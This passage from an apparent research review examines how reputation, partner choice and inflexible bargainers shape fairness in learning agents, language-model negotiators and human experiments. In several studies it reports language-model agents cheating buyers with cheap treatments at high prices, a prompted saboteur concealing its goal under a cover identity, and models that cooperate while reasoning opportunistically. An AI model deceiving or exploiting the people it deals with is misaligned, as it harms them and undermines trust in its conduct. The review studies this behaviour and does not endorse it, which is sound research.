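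The learners were continuous-action learning automata. Such a learner keeps an average and a spread, tries both the average and a random number near it, and moves the average towards whichever earned more. De Jong and colleagues added a rule that when both attempts failed, a proposer raised its offer and a responder lowered its threshold. Learners therefore always conceded after both attempts failed, whereas fixed agents never did.

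In the versions with rewiring, an agent could replace its link to a neighbour with a link to one of that neighbour's neighbours. The probability of doing so was the agent's own number minus the neighbour's, divided by 10. For example, an agent at 4.5 had a 40% chance of dropping a neighbour at 0.5.

The researchers ran each version 50 times, for 3,000 games per agent. The results are for 200 agents, and the average strategy includes the fixed agents.

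| Fixed agents | Average strategy, no rewiring | Games ending in a deal, no rewiring | Average strategy, rewiring | Games ending in a deal, rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 63% | 0.01 | 62% |
| 30% | 2.64 | 57% | 4.45 | 87% |
| 50% | 4.17 | 70% | 4.47 | 91% |
| 80% | 4.47 | 88% | 4.49 | 97% |

Without agents with fixed strategies, offers fell to almost nothing, whether or not agents could change partners by rewiring their links. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to the learning method, which moved strategies down more easily than up.

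Fixed agents changed this, and rewiring made them far more influential. With 30% fixed agents, the population took about 2,800 games per agent to settle without rewiring and about 540 with it. In a population of 100 with rewiring, 10% fixed agents were enough to bring the average close to 4.5, and one agent ended up linked to 70 others. Agents rewired fewer than 1,000 times in a typical run, a tiny fraction of the number of games played.

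In this simulation, partner choice helped inflexible agents impose their terms, which happened to be nearly equal. The rewiring rule helped them because agents only cut links with neighbours whose number was lower than their own, so a low offer could lose an agent its partners but a high threshold could not. Learners also couldn't discover that avoiding inflexible agents was beneficial, because the rule for cutting links was fixed in advance.

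The design also can't represent an agent that exploits its partners. An agent fixed at 7 would insist on 7 as a responder but would also offer 7 as a proposer, and would average 5 if everybody agreed to its terms. A coercive agent would offer 3 and insist on 7. De Jong and colleagues chose to use one number per agent after early tests with separate offers and thresholds, in which the learners' offers moved towards the lowest threshold among the agents they met. When a fixed agent offered 4.5 but accepted 1, the learners soon offered and accepted 1, despite its generous offers.

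### Why reputation made no difference on the network

De Jong and colleagues also let responders spread information about the offers they had received. The information could travel up to five steps through a second network, with a lower chance of arriving at each step. In the model by Nowak and colleagues, by contrast, proposers learned what responders had accepted. Toughness could have consequences in both models, but in De Jong and colleagues' model the tough party would be a proposer who made low offers.

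The researchers tested three uses of this information:

- **Choosing whom to play.** Agents were more likely to play neighbours with a record of high offers. The results did not differ significantly from those without reputation. Even with only 50 agents, about a quarter of the reports an agent received concerned one of its neighbours, so it nearly always had to guess their strategies from the population average.
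- **Cutting links.** Agents could drop a neighbour on the strength of a report, without having played it. They rewired about twice as often, but this did not improve the results, because they would soon have met the same neighbours anyway.
- **Refusing to play.** An agent could decline a game with a neighbour it considered less cooperative than itself. The option was available with and without reputation, and it did harm in both cases. Only about half of the possible games took place, and although more than 80% of those ended in a deal, the agents had trouble settling on a common strategy.

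If half of the games take place and 80% of them succeed, only about 40% of all possible games end in a deal, compared with more than 80% with rewiring. Agents refused to play neighbours with different strategies, so they never learned from those neighbours. Similarly, in coercive bargaining, a hard bargainer that others refuse to meet gets no evidence that a softer demand would have succeeded. Avoidance lowers its income but may also prevent it from learning to change.

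The first two results are weak evidence on whether reputation would work with better information. Agents had either too few relevant reports or reports about partners they were about to meet. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment with partner selection, by contrast, every agent saw the last action of every potential partner.

### Learning to hold out against one partner

To build a reputation for toughness, agents must sometimes refuse offers. Whether reinforcement learners learn to do this depends on what they can remember and how much they value later rewards.

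In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues trained a proposer and a responder together, rewarding each with the money it received from a $10 split. The responder learned to accept any split, and the proposer learned to make very unequal offers. The responder saw only the current offer, so it could not connect a rejection with a better offer later.

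The researchers then trained two other responders to imitate the choices a language model, GPT-4, made when asked to act as an ordinary person or as someone who cared about fairness. The responder imitating an ordinary person rejected offers below 20%, and the proposer settled on offering $2. The one imitating a fair-minded person rejected unbalanced offers, and the proposer settled on offering about half. All three responders played the same game, and the most demanding one got the most. Its threshold came from its training data, not from learning that rejecting offers would increase its payoff, and the proposer adapted to it.

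Designers can also include fairness in the reward. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) does this in a spatial ultimatum game, where Q-learners pursue both their own payoff and fairness. Responders' strategies did not change steadily in one direction as the pressure for fairness increased.

Learners can learn to refuse low offers without such help if they play the same partner repeatedly. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learners alternate between proposer and responder. The proposer offered a low share, half, or a high share, and the responder chose one of the same shares as the least it would accept. Before choosing, each learner saw the previous round's offer and threshold. Agents that gave a lot of weight to both past experience (through a low learning rate) and future rewards mostly settled on fair offers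 and thresholds. Agents that gave little weight to one or the other mostly settled on low offers and thresholds.

The size of the low offer also mattered. In the table below, the last column gives approximate results for a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The other columns show the responder's trade-off when the sum is 10.

| Low offer | Loss from one refusal | Gain per later round if the proposer then offers 5 | Share of fair choices |
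|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | nearly all |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 80% |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | about half |

If the proposer gives in immediately, a responder that rejects an offer of 1 recovers its loss in the next round, while one that rejects an offer of 4.5 needs nine rounds. Fairness was least common where responders lost the most and gained the least by holding out.

The learning process resembled the war of attrition in Abreu and Gul's model, in that the outcome depended on which agent gave way first. The agents first dropped combinations that produced no deals. When they were left with a low offer and a low threshold, the responder would sometimes raise its threshold to half, and deals would fail. The fair split became stable if the proposer then raised its offer; otherwise the responder went back to accepting the low offer, and that became stable. The results were similar when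 each agent kept the same role throughout, so they did not depend on the responder being able to retaliate as a proposer.

*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) uses an evolutionary model to study repeated play between separate populations of proposers and responders. A player could always choose low, always choose half, or adjust to the other side's last move. In short games, fairness could persist when both sides adjusted to each other. In longer games, it required a responder that always demanded half and a proposer that adjusted to the responder.

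Their payoff rules show why an accommodating responder fails in long games. When the sum is 10, a proposer that always offers 2 gets nothing in the first round, because the responder demands 5. The responder then lowers its demand to 2, and the proposer gets 8 in every later round, compared with 5 per round from fair offers. Always offering 2 therefore earns more than fair offers once the game lasts more than about 2.7 rounds on average. Against a responder that never lowers its demand, the same proposer gets nothing.

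The stable arrangement therefore pairs an inflexible player with one that gives way. A proposer that always offers 5 would sustain fairness less well, because responders would gain nothing by maintaining their thresholds, and those that accept low offers could spread with no visible effect until greedy proposers appeared.

### Walking away from a deal as a learned threat

Chang's 2020 study moved from single offers to alternating offers over three issues. One neural network decided what to offer and another decided whether to accept. Both learned from the rewards their choices produced, and failing to reach a deal before the deadline was the worst outcome for each side.

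When the agents trained against each other, the offering side earned more at first because the accepting side took whatever it was offered. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the accepting side learned to let some negotiations fail. Both sides' rewards dropped to −1. The offering side then began to offer more, and the splits became fairer.

Chang calls this a non-credible threat, one that a perfectly rational agent would not carry out because it would suffer too. Nobody announced the threat, and the offering side learned of it by experiencing breakdowns. Chang notes that the effect is similar to that of a firm responder in the model by Nowak and colleagues, but here the learner faced one opponent that kept adapting to it.

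This result contrasts with *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, in which no population learned to punish defectors when punishing left the punisher with a net loss. Chang's accepting side did learn to cause breakdowns that reduced its own payoff. This is probably in part because it benefited directly when its opponent became more generous, while a punisher in the other simulation shared much of the benefit with everyone else who later met the defector.

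The agents did not learn a general preference for fair splits. Against opponents that lowered their demands on a fixed schedule, they learned to wait and take more. Against a tit-for-tat negotiator that matched concessions, they got everything on the two issues they valued most. They reached a balanced result with a tit-for-tat agent that also estimated their preferences. This suggests that a learner able to refuse bad terms can also recognise an opponent that will accept them. Chang tested only one ordering of the parties' priorities across the three issues, so it is unclear how often the agents would behave this way in other settings.

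### Choosing who negotiates

Agents may also choose who bargains on their behalf, as a union does when it elects a negotiator. *Dynamics of Fairness in Groups of Autonomous Learning Agents* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) found that, among reinforcement learners, proposers made fairer offers to groups with stricter rules for accepting. A strict group rule affects offers much as a high individual acceptance threshold does.

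*Fairness in multiplayer Ultimatum Games through moderate Responder selection* (Santos and Bloembergen, 2019) uses an evolutionary model to study which responders a group should select. A group of proposers makes an offer to a group of responders, who generally reject it if the average offer is below their average threshold. Selecting the least demanding responders kept offers unfair, while selecting the most demanding left everyone worse off because so many proposals failed. Selecting moderate responders gave the fairest results overall.

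The failures suggest that inflexible agents don't always gain from their inflexibility. A high threshold raises offers only if proposers learn about it and adjust quickly enough. Until they do, it mainly reduces the agreement rate. A group that could advertise its negotiators' thresholds might avoid some rejections, which could make the most demanding negotiators more attractive to it.

Here the responders' group picks its own representatives, and proposers cannot switch to another group with a more accommodating team. The result therefore concerns losses from rejected deals, not from lost partners.

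### Which designs had reputation, choice and inflexible players

| Work | Reputation | Partner choice | Inflexible players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowak and colleagues | Deals the responder accepted in the past | No | Responders with a firm threshold |
| Krakovská and colleagues | None, but responders see current offers | Responders choose a proposer | None |
| Takesue and colleagues | None | Agents cut links after their worst game | None |
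| De Jong and colleagues | Proposers' past offers, in some versions | Rewiring, choosing neighbours or refusing to play, in some versions | Agents fixed at 4.5 |
| Coletta and colleagues | None | No | None by design; two responders imitated set demonstrations |
| Zheng and colleagues | None beyond the partner's last move | No | None |
| Mandal and colleagues | None beyond the partner's last move | No | Players that always choose low or always choose half |
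| Chang | None | No | None in self-play |
| Santos and Bloembergen | None | Groups choose their own representatives | None by design; one version selects the most demanding responders |

Most work on reputation in the ultimatum game has used agents that copy successful neighbours. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists reputation among the causes of fairness in such models. It describes two reinforcement-learning studies of fairness without mentioning reputation in its account of either, though it cites several on reputation and cooperation.

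Only the network simulation by de Jong and colleagues combined reputation, partner choice and inflexible players, and its records included offers but not thresholds. The researchers considered letting agents use reputations to choose new partners directly, instead of linking to a random neighbour of the partner they had dropped. They decided against it because agents making low offers could then quickly find generous agents and try to exploit them. In preliminary tests, this broke up the network's structure, which the researchers warn could seriously hinder agreement.

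## Language-model agents that negotiate, remember and threaten

The learners in these ultimatum games judged one another, if at all, by simple numbers such as past offers. Language models can negotiate in words over several issues, read the transcript afterwards and form an opinion of each party. A hard bargainer's reputation then depends on what the models regard as good conduct, and its effect on how they use that opinion. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied both with TASMAN, a series of negotiations in which agents keep trust scores for one another.

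### Five parties and a saboteur

Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, one of them a permit programme for freight hubs. Each project had five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Every agent had private points for each option, up to 100 in total, and a threshold equal to what it would get without a deal. Agents took turns proposing a complete deal, and the others voted on it. A deal passed if four of the five agents accepted it, counting the proposer. The negotiation ended after 15 rounds without a deal.

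The main setting had five agents. Two were honest hard bargainers, prompted to ignore pressure and to reject deals that barely cleared their threshold unless they had strong evidence that the others had no more to give. This made them less rigid than the commitment types of bargaining theory, who never concede. Two others were pragmatic and would take any reasonable deal. The fifth was a saboteur that did best if no deal passed. It had a cover identity, and its prompt included a warning that a party the others saw as a constant blocker would lose influence. A second setting had one hard bargainer and three pragmatic agents.

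Each project in the main setting had 8 to 10 deals that all four honest parties could accept. Because the saboteur would normally vote no, these deals needed all four honest votes, so one hard bargainer could block any of them by holding out.

After each negotiation, every agent read the public transcript and updated a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting from 0.5. Agents carried only these scores into the next negotiation. The design therefore resembles a public record that each reader interprets for itself.

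The same five parties met every time and could not choose one another, exclude the saboteur or look for other partners. This fixed the number of matches in the identity that multiplies matches, agreement rate and share, so a bad reputation could only affect how often an agent's proposals passed and on what terms.

### What each scoring method counts against a hard bargainer

Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of scoring trust, which treat firmness quite differently.

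The beta reputation system is an older statistical method that they adapted to language models. The model counts positive and negative observations of each party, and a program calculates the score. Each negotiation adds at most one unit of evidence, which the program splits between positive and negative in proportion to the counts, after reducing all earlier evidence by 10%. The score is:

**trust = (positive evidence + 1) / (positive evidence + negative evidence + 2)**

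Under the instructions, breaking a commitment and raising a new objection without explanation after the others have met the old one both count as negative observations. Keeping a commitment and accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions count as positive. Firmness, rejections and unmet demands are not negative by themselves.

Suppose a bargainer announces that it will sign only if it gets a certain option, and it signs each time it gets that option. If the models apply the instructions as written and find nothing else to count, its score rises to 0.67 after one negotiation and about 0.84 after five. A bargainer that makes the same demand but never gets that option stays at 0.5. This method therefore gives the best reputation to the inflexible bargainer whose demands succeed.

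The rubric method is harsher. The model calculates five measures for each party and chooses how to weight them:

- how often the party was among the rejecters when a proposal failed by a single vote
- how much support its own proposals received
- how often it rejected a proposal that few others rejected
- how often its own proposals failed by a single vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

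Only the last of these concerns consistency. If a hard bargainer and the saboteur are the only two to reject a proposal, their scores for blame and unusual rejection are the same, even though the hard bargainer wanted a better deal and the saboteur wanted no deal.

In the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria and reports roughly how much weight it gave each one. Both this method and the rubric method combine 70% of the old score with 30% of the new assessment.

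### Identifying the saboteur

Sarker and colleagues counted a detection when an honest agent gave the saboteur its single lowest trust score. Random scoring would produce a detection about a quarter of the time, since each agent scores four others. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, detection rates were between 82.5% and 100%.

The experiments focused on two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, both with reasoning. The table gives detection rates averaged over all 20 negotiations in the main setting. Each range covers agents with and without instructions on how to use the scores.

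| Scoring method | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 89.5% to 95.4% for the two models together | 89.5% to 95.4% for the two models together |
| Rubric | 74.0% to 76.9% | 95.5% to 97.4% |
| Free-form | 97.8% to 98.1% | 75.1% to 89.2% |

The models were therefore fairly good at telling an honest hard bargainer from a party that wanted no deal, even though both rejected many proposals. But such a saboteur is easier to detect than a coercive bargainer, because the saboteur's votes serve a goal that conflicts with its cover story. A coercive bargainer wants a deal on its own terms and can say so openly.

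Detection also depended on the saboteur's ability. Under free-form scoring with instructions, agents detected a saboteur played by Gemini in 96.6% to 98.8% of assessments and one played by Grok in 89.2% to 96.0%.

### Why accurate scores did not raise agreement

Knowing who the saboteur was did not reliably help the honest agents reach deals. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement. "Two" and "one" refer to the number of hard bargainers. The agents' own scores come from the free-form method.

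| Trust scores shown | Instructions on use | Gemini, two | Gemini, one | Grok, two | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| All fixed at 0.5 | Yes | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Random | Yes | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Agents' own | No | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Agents' own | Yes | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |

Each figure comes from ten runs of 20 negotiations, with margins of error of roughly 5 to 11 points. Without instructions, no scoring method raised agreement significantly for either model. With instructions, scores raised Grok's agreement by 12 points when there were two hard bargainers and by 23 points when there was one. They raised Gemini's by 16 points with one hard bargainer but did not raise it with two.

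The rows with fixed and random scores are controls that test whether the instructions helped simply by encouraging agents to compromise. When every score was 0.5, the instructions mostly lowered agreement. With random scores, no change from the version without trust was statistically significant. The instructions therefore helped only when the scores carried real information.

A third control, which Sarker and colleagues ran only for Grok, tested whether the instructions improved the scores agents formed or how agents used them. Agents first negotiated and formed scores without instructions. New agents then received those scores along with the instructions. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0% under the beta reputation system, from 37.0% to 65.0% under the rubric and from 45.0% to 61.5% under free-form scoring. Letting agents form their own scores under the instructions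 did not raise agreement significantly further. With two hard bargainers, giving agents the earlier scores and the instructions raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 percentage points, within the margin of error.

In most failed negotiations, an honest party proposed a deal that every honest party could accept, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. This happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores in the main setting and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases did it recognise in its private reasoning that its own vote was decisive.

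The result covers a narrow range of models. Versions of DeepSeek and GPT with reasoning reached agreement in about 95% of negotiations without trust scores, so they had little room to improve. Versions of Grok and GPT without reasoning often accepted deals below their own thresholds. All the models were small or fast, and Sarker and colleagues prompted them to use trust scores rather than training them to. Agents that learned from their payoffs might learn on their own how to use the scores.

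### When consistency and compromise conflict

The free-form method shows which criteria the models use when they aren't given any. In the main setting, Gemini and Grok gave 73% to 77% of their reported weight to two criteria, consistency with stated priorities and willingness to compromise. Obstruction got at most 3.3%. The other models showed a similar pattern.

A bargainer that never lowers its demand scores high on consistency and low on compromise, so its reputation depends on how a model weights the two. Without instructions, Grok put 53.0% of its weight on consistency and 21.5% on compromise, while Gemini put 38.2% and 34.7%. If an inflexible bargainer scores 1 for consistency, 0 for compromise and a neutral 0.5 on everything else, its overall score is 0.66 with Grok's weights and 0.52 with Gemini's. An agent could therefore gain trust by refusing to lower its demand, as long as it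 was open about it.

This calculation assumes that the agents applied their reported weights exactly, which they may not have done. They also revised their criteria after almost every negotiation. But their scores suggest that firmness can look trustworthy, at least to other firm agents. Under free-form scoring with instructions, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.555, while its pragmatic agents gave it 0.308. The hard bargainers often read the saboteur's steady rejections as predictable and reliable, while the pragmatic agents read them as inflexible and uncooperative. Each agent always played the same role, so differences between the parties could explain part of the difference in scores. The beta reputation system and the rubric, which gave both types a shared definition of trust, largely removed the gap.

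So the same public conduct gave one agent two reputations. If agents could choose their partners, pragmatic agents might avoid a firm bargainer while other firm bargainers kept dealing with it.

Scores did affect votes. On deals that cleared the voter's threshold, agents accepted 46% to 58% of proposals from parties they trusted and 18.5% to 42% from parties they distrusted. In most conditions, at least 69% of the low-trust votes concerned the saboteur's proposals. The exception was Gemini with the rubric, where the share was only 27% to 30% and most of the other low-trust votes concerned honest hard bargainers.

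TASMAN's closest evidence of a penalty for hard bargaining is that honest agents acquired poor reputations partly by refusing deals, and voters were then less willing to accept profitable offers from parties with poor reputations. But the rubric's measures largely built in this penalty, and other methods did not produce it to the same extent. Hard bargainers may also have made less generous offers, which voters would reject more often whatever the bargainer's reputation. The comparison includes only offers above the voter's threshold, but does not match them by value.

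The instructions may also have helped some hard bargainers by telling voters that a bearable deal from trusted parties was probably close to the best available, because those parties had not misrepresented their positions before. An agent known for meaning what it said could therefore expect others to take its demands at face value, which could lead them to concede more.

Proposers had a similar reason to give way. The instructions told them to stop trying to win over a party whose vote was already lost and to satisfy everyone else. Without the saboteur's vote, a deal needed every honest party, so a proposer who recognised the saboteur had to give more weight to the hard bargainers' demands. The share of proposals that agents designed to pass without the saboteur's vote rose from at most 13% without trust scores to between 41% and 52% with scores and instructions.

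Sarker and colleagues report the average gain of the honest parties, so it is unclear whether the hard bargainers benefited more than the pragmatic ones. Grok's hard bargainers became more willing to settle when they had the instructions, which suggests that they made some of the concessions.

### A market where buyers could leave

Agents in TASMAN could not respond to a low opinion of another agent by dealing with someone else. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, gave buyers that option but studied cheating rather than coercion.

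Four sellers and four buyers, all played by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only sellers knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. Each seller posted a price for each treatment, and each buyer then chose a seller or left the market with 1.6. Buyers who chose a seller paid whether or not their problem was solved, and received 10 only if it was.

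In markets with reputation, sellers kept the same label from round to round, so buyers could connect each seller with their own past results from that seller. Otherwise, the labels changed between rounds. Buyers never saw, in either case, how a seller had treated others. The researchers also varied the sellers' instructions and ran 15 markets in each condition.

In the version without legal restrictions on sellers, reputation had opposite effects depending on whether the prompt told sellers to care only about their own payoff or gave them no objective. The table shows the four buyers' combined earnings over 16 rounds. If they had always stayed out, the total would have been about 102.

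| Instructions to sellers | Buyers' income with reputation | Buyers' income without reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 55 | 160 |
| No objective | 184 | 103 |

Self-interested sellers almost always intended to give buyers with big problems the cheap treatment and charge the high price, whether or not buyers could recognise the sellers. Sellers without an objective intended to do this slightly less often when buyers could recognise them. Sellers prompted to care only about fairness or the total payoff rarely gave too little treatment, but those prompted for fairness gave unnecessary expensive treatments more often when buyers could recognise them.

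Buyers had good reason to leave the self-interested sellers. A seller that always gives the cheap treatment solves half of the problems, so a visit is worth 5 minus the high price. At a price of 4, a visit is worth 1, less than the 1.6 for staying out. High prices in these markets stayed between 4 and 6, yet nearly all buyers took part from the fourth round on. Erlei and Meub conclude that repeated dealing failed to restrain the sellers because buyers did not enforce honesty.

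Buyers had several sellers to choose from, information about how each had treated them, and a better outside option, yet they still went back. This is a problem for the argument that reputation would restrain coercive agents, because a coercive agent loses partners only if they recognise that leaving is better and then leave.

However, buyers did respond to prices. Almost none entered at the opening prices, and sellers then cut their prices until buyers came in. An inflexible demand is more like a high price than like cheating, because it is easier to see than poor service. If several sellers were competing, agents like these might well avoid one that openly demanded 7 out of 10, even if they ignored its history, because they would be comparing current offers, as the responders did in Krakovská and colleagues' model.

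A single sentence in the sellers' prompt reversed reputation's effect on buyers, so the market results do not clearly support either side on reputation itself. Experiments with people have used the same market, and Erlei and Meub found that reputation's benefits were less stable among language models than among people.

### Negotiation and good conduct without a record

Studies in which agents have no reputation show how they behave without the influence of a record. A reputation effect is a change from that baseline.

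Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational players. The value of a deal fell with each round, so the delay lost them between 21% and 34% of the value they could have shared.

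Because negotiations so rarely broke down, these agents would have little experience of losing a deal by asking for too much. The high agreement rate suggests that models with ordinary instructions prefer a poor deal to none, which would favour a hard bargainer. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the weakest models even accepted contracts that lost money for one party, while the strongest never did. The agreement rate covers only the demands the models happened to make, so it doesn't show that a harsh demand would succeed.

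TASMAN's agents reached agreement much less often, but two of them had instructions to hold out and a third had the goal of avoiding a deal. Prompts can therefore change how often agents refuse, and partner loss will look larger when they refuse more often.

The split of the value depended mainly on patience. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each would lose from delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in the split produced by their design. A company that delegates bargaining can instruct its agent to act as if delay hardly mattered, even when the company loses a lot from delay. Choosing this instruction well raised the company's real payoff.

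This resembles Schelling's house buyer, who gained by giving up his freedom to pay more. The company's agent benefits from a patience that the company doesn't have. In the experiment both agents knew the announced figures, so an agent didn't need to prove its patience. In a real market it would have to, and a reputation for refusing to give way in long negotiations could serve as proof.

The split of value also depended on the provider. When the same model played both sides, buyers got about 40% of the value with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when selling to other providers' models. An agent that learned which model it was facing could use these patterns without knowing the other agent's history. A reputation might therefore attach to a model, and every agent running on it would get the same treatment.

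Liang and Xu also describe two larger trials. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues reported on an international competition among negotiating agents, with 182,812 negotiations and 286 people writing prompts, and identified prompt strategy as a central influence on outcomes. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents traded real belongings for the company's employees, and more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. Liang and Xu found that greater capability did not give the same advantage across providers, since the Qwen model, though highly capable, did poorly as a seller. As Liang and Xu describe them, the trials compared prompts and capability, not what agents knew about their counterparts' past.

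Models can also cooperate anonymously. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, gave language models the profiles of real survey respondents and had them play a trust game. One player chose how much of $10 to send to an anonymous partner. The amount tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. Partners generally returned more when they received more, and senders made a profit at most amounts.

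In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, by contrast, models told to maximise their own points hardly cooperated in a trust game they played once. Guan and colleagues used different games and models, and they also asked the models to act as particular people. If an agent with such a persona is generous while its record is visible, the persona may be the reason. Only a comparison with the same agent when its record is hidden can show whether reputation made it more generous.

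An agent's actions may also give a misleading picture of its intentions. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and 50 people on 24 games, including the ultimatum game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They scored each player's actions, stated reasons and messages to others, using another language model to judge the reasons and messages.

In some cases, agents cooperated while reasoning opportunistically, which would not be apparent from their actions alone. This supports the argument in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that early good conduct is weak evidence about what an agent will do when the stakes rise. The support is limited because a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it decides. The best models scored higher than people on task outcomes, but people's actions, reasons and messages were more consistent with one another.

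These scores are hard to apply to bargaining. In the ultimatum game, GPT-5.1 had a behaviour score of 95 out of 100 and the human participants 93. The score combines several measures, so it doesn't show what an agent offered or refused. A single score can't distinguish a generous proposer from a firm responder, though the two would affect a population very differently.

### How researchers test threats

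The agents in these studies could refuse a deal but could not threaten to harm another party in any other way. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* examines such threats from the target's side.

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent to draw threats away from things its user cares about. Researchers have used the goal of preventing others from burning their own money. If the agent cares about this as much as about real harm, a threatener can threaten to burn $100 instead of spending $100 on damaging the user's business. This threat is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the user loses nothing.

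The researchers built 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a restaurant owner turns down a paid listing in a business directory because he has heard of the company's reputation for deception. The company then demands that he buy the listing. Each scenario has three versions of the threat, which cost the threatener the same amount:

- **An ordinary threat.** The company will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant.
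- **A surrogate threat.** The company will burn its own money.
- **An irrelevant threat.** The threatener will spend money on something that harms nobody, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

The restaurant owner avoids a company with a bad reputation, in line with the partner-choice argument, but the company can still threaten him.

For each threat, the model had to give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it gave in, then measured the squared difference between its rate for surrogate threats and its original rate for ordinary ones, averaged over the scenarios. A method works well if this difference is small, whatever the original rate was, so the test measures whether a model treats both kinds of threat alike, not whether it responds to them sensibly.

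The researchers compared four methods. The first only described the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second fine-tuned the model, training it further on example responses. In the third, the model worked in three separate steps: it decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and responded to the translation. The fourth used the same steps with a model fine-tuned to translate.

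Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The fine-tuning results come from GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study appeared, so they may not hold for newer models.

The preliminary tests are more relevant to reputation. Some models almost never gave in to any threat. Others, including strong ones, were often as likely to give in to pointless threats as to ordinary ones. The researchers could not have tested their methods on these responses, so they rewrote the prompt to make responses more varied and to stop models from giving in to pointless threats.

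A record of carrying out threats doesn't help an agent whose targets always refuse or always give in. The default behaviour of some of these models would have made such a record worthless, so researchers have to check how targets respond to threats before testing for reputation effects.

Surrogate goals would also leave the threatener's incentive to build a reputation intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threatener makes 100 threats and carries out the 40 that targets refuse, losing 100 each time. Targets lose 20,000 if the threats are ordinary and each one carried out does 500 of damage, but nothing if all the threats are surrogate ones. In both cases the threatener loses 4,000, gains 60 concessions and has a record of 40 threats carried out. Targets who see this record have the same reason to believe its next threat.

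The method works only if the threatener believes that the agent cares about burned money. A visible record of the agent giving in to surrogate threats as often as to ordinary ones would be good evidence that it does, but it would also show every other threatener how often the agent gives in.

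## Experiments with people on tough reputations and partner choice

Human bargaining is a useful comparison because reinforcement learners start without bargaining habits and language models pick some up from text that people wrote. Economists and biologists have run laboratory experiments, with real money, on how people bargain when others can see their record and when others can walk away.

### A record of rejections

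Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, had people play the ultimatum game for 10 money units in two conditions of ten rounds each. Proposers met a new responder every round, and responders stated the smallest amount they would accept. Proposers saw the responder's past rejections in the reputation condition but knew nothing about the responder's past in the baseline condition.

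Responders who began in the baseline condition had an average acceptance threshold of about 3. This average rose immediately to more than 4 when they moved to the reputation condition, and proposers had to raise their offers. Among responders who began in the reputation condition, thresholds fell as soon as proposers could no longer see their records. Of 94 responders, 82% set a higher threshold when proposers could see their record, and most of the others kept theirs about the same.

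The evolutionary model by Nowak and colleagues predicts this effect, but it appeared strikingly fast. Thresholds rose before responders had any experience of the new condition, so they must have worked out that a tough reputation would be profitable. A responder who rejects an offer of 3 loses 3. If the rejection raises every later offer by 1, the responder recovers the loss in three rounds, so in a ten-round game it makes sense to refuse until about the seventh round. A reinforcement learner would have to discover this delayed return by trial and error.

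The same review describes experiments in which people could pay to help a stranger. People helped in 37% of cases when they could not gain a reputation by doing so, and in 74% when they could. Public records therefore made helpers more generous and responders more demanding, as both built the reputation likely to bring them better treatment later.

Proposers could not avoid the tougher responders. If offers equalled the thresholds, a responder with a threshold of 4 would earn a third more per deal than one with a threshold of 3, so it would earn less overall only if it lost more than a quarter of its matches.

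### Imitating a player who will not yield

Responders in that experiment built a reputation over several games. Embrey and colleagues tested whether people also build one within a single negotiation, as in Abreu and Gul's model. Two players each made a claim, and if the claims were incompatible, each kept choosing between insisting and giving in. The researchers included some players who always insisted on a fixed demand.

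Some people imitated these inflexible players, as the model predicts. Others avoided conflict by opening with a demand low enough to fit the inflexible players' claims. But people made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts for rational players, and their conflicts lasted longer and wasted more of the value at stake.

*The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* added an exit to a richer version of the game, in which players took turns making offers and could change their demands. The sum shrank by 10% after each round. In some conditions, people knew they had a one-in-four chance of meeting a computer player that always demanded 70%. In some, either player could end the negotiation, which gave each of them a third of the remaining sum, slightly more than the 30% that the computer player would leave them.

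The table shows how often people opened by demanding more than two thirds, after the first three games.

| | No outside option | Outside option of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Computer players who demand 70% | about 45% | 13% |
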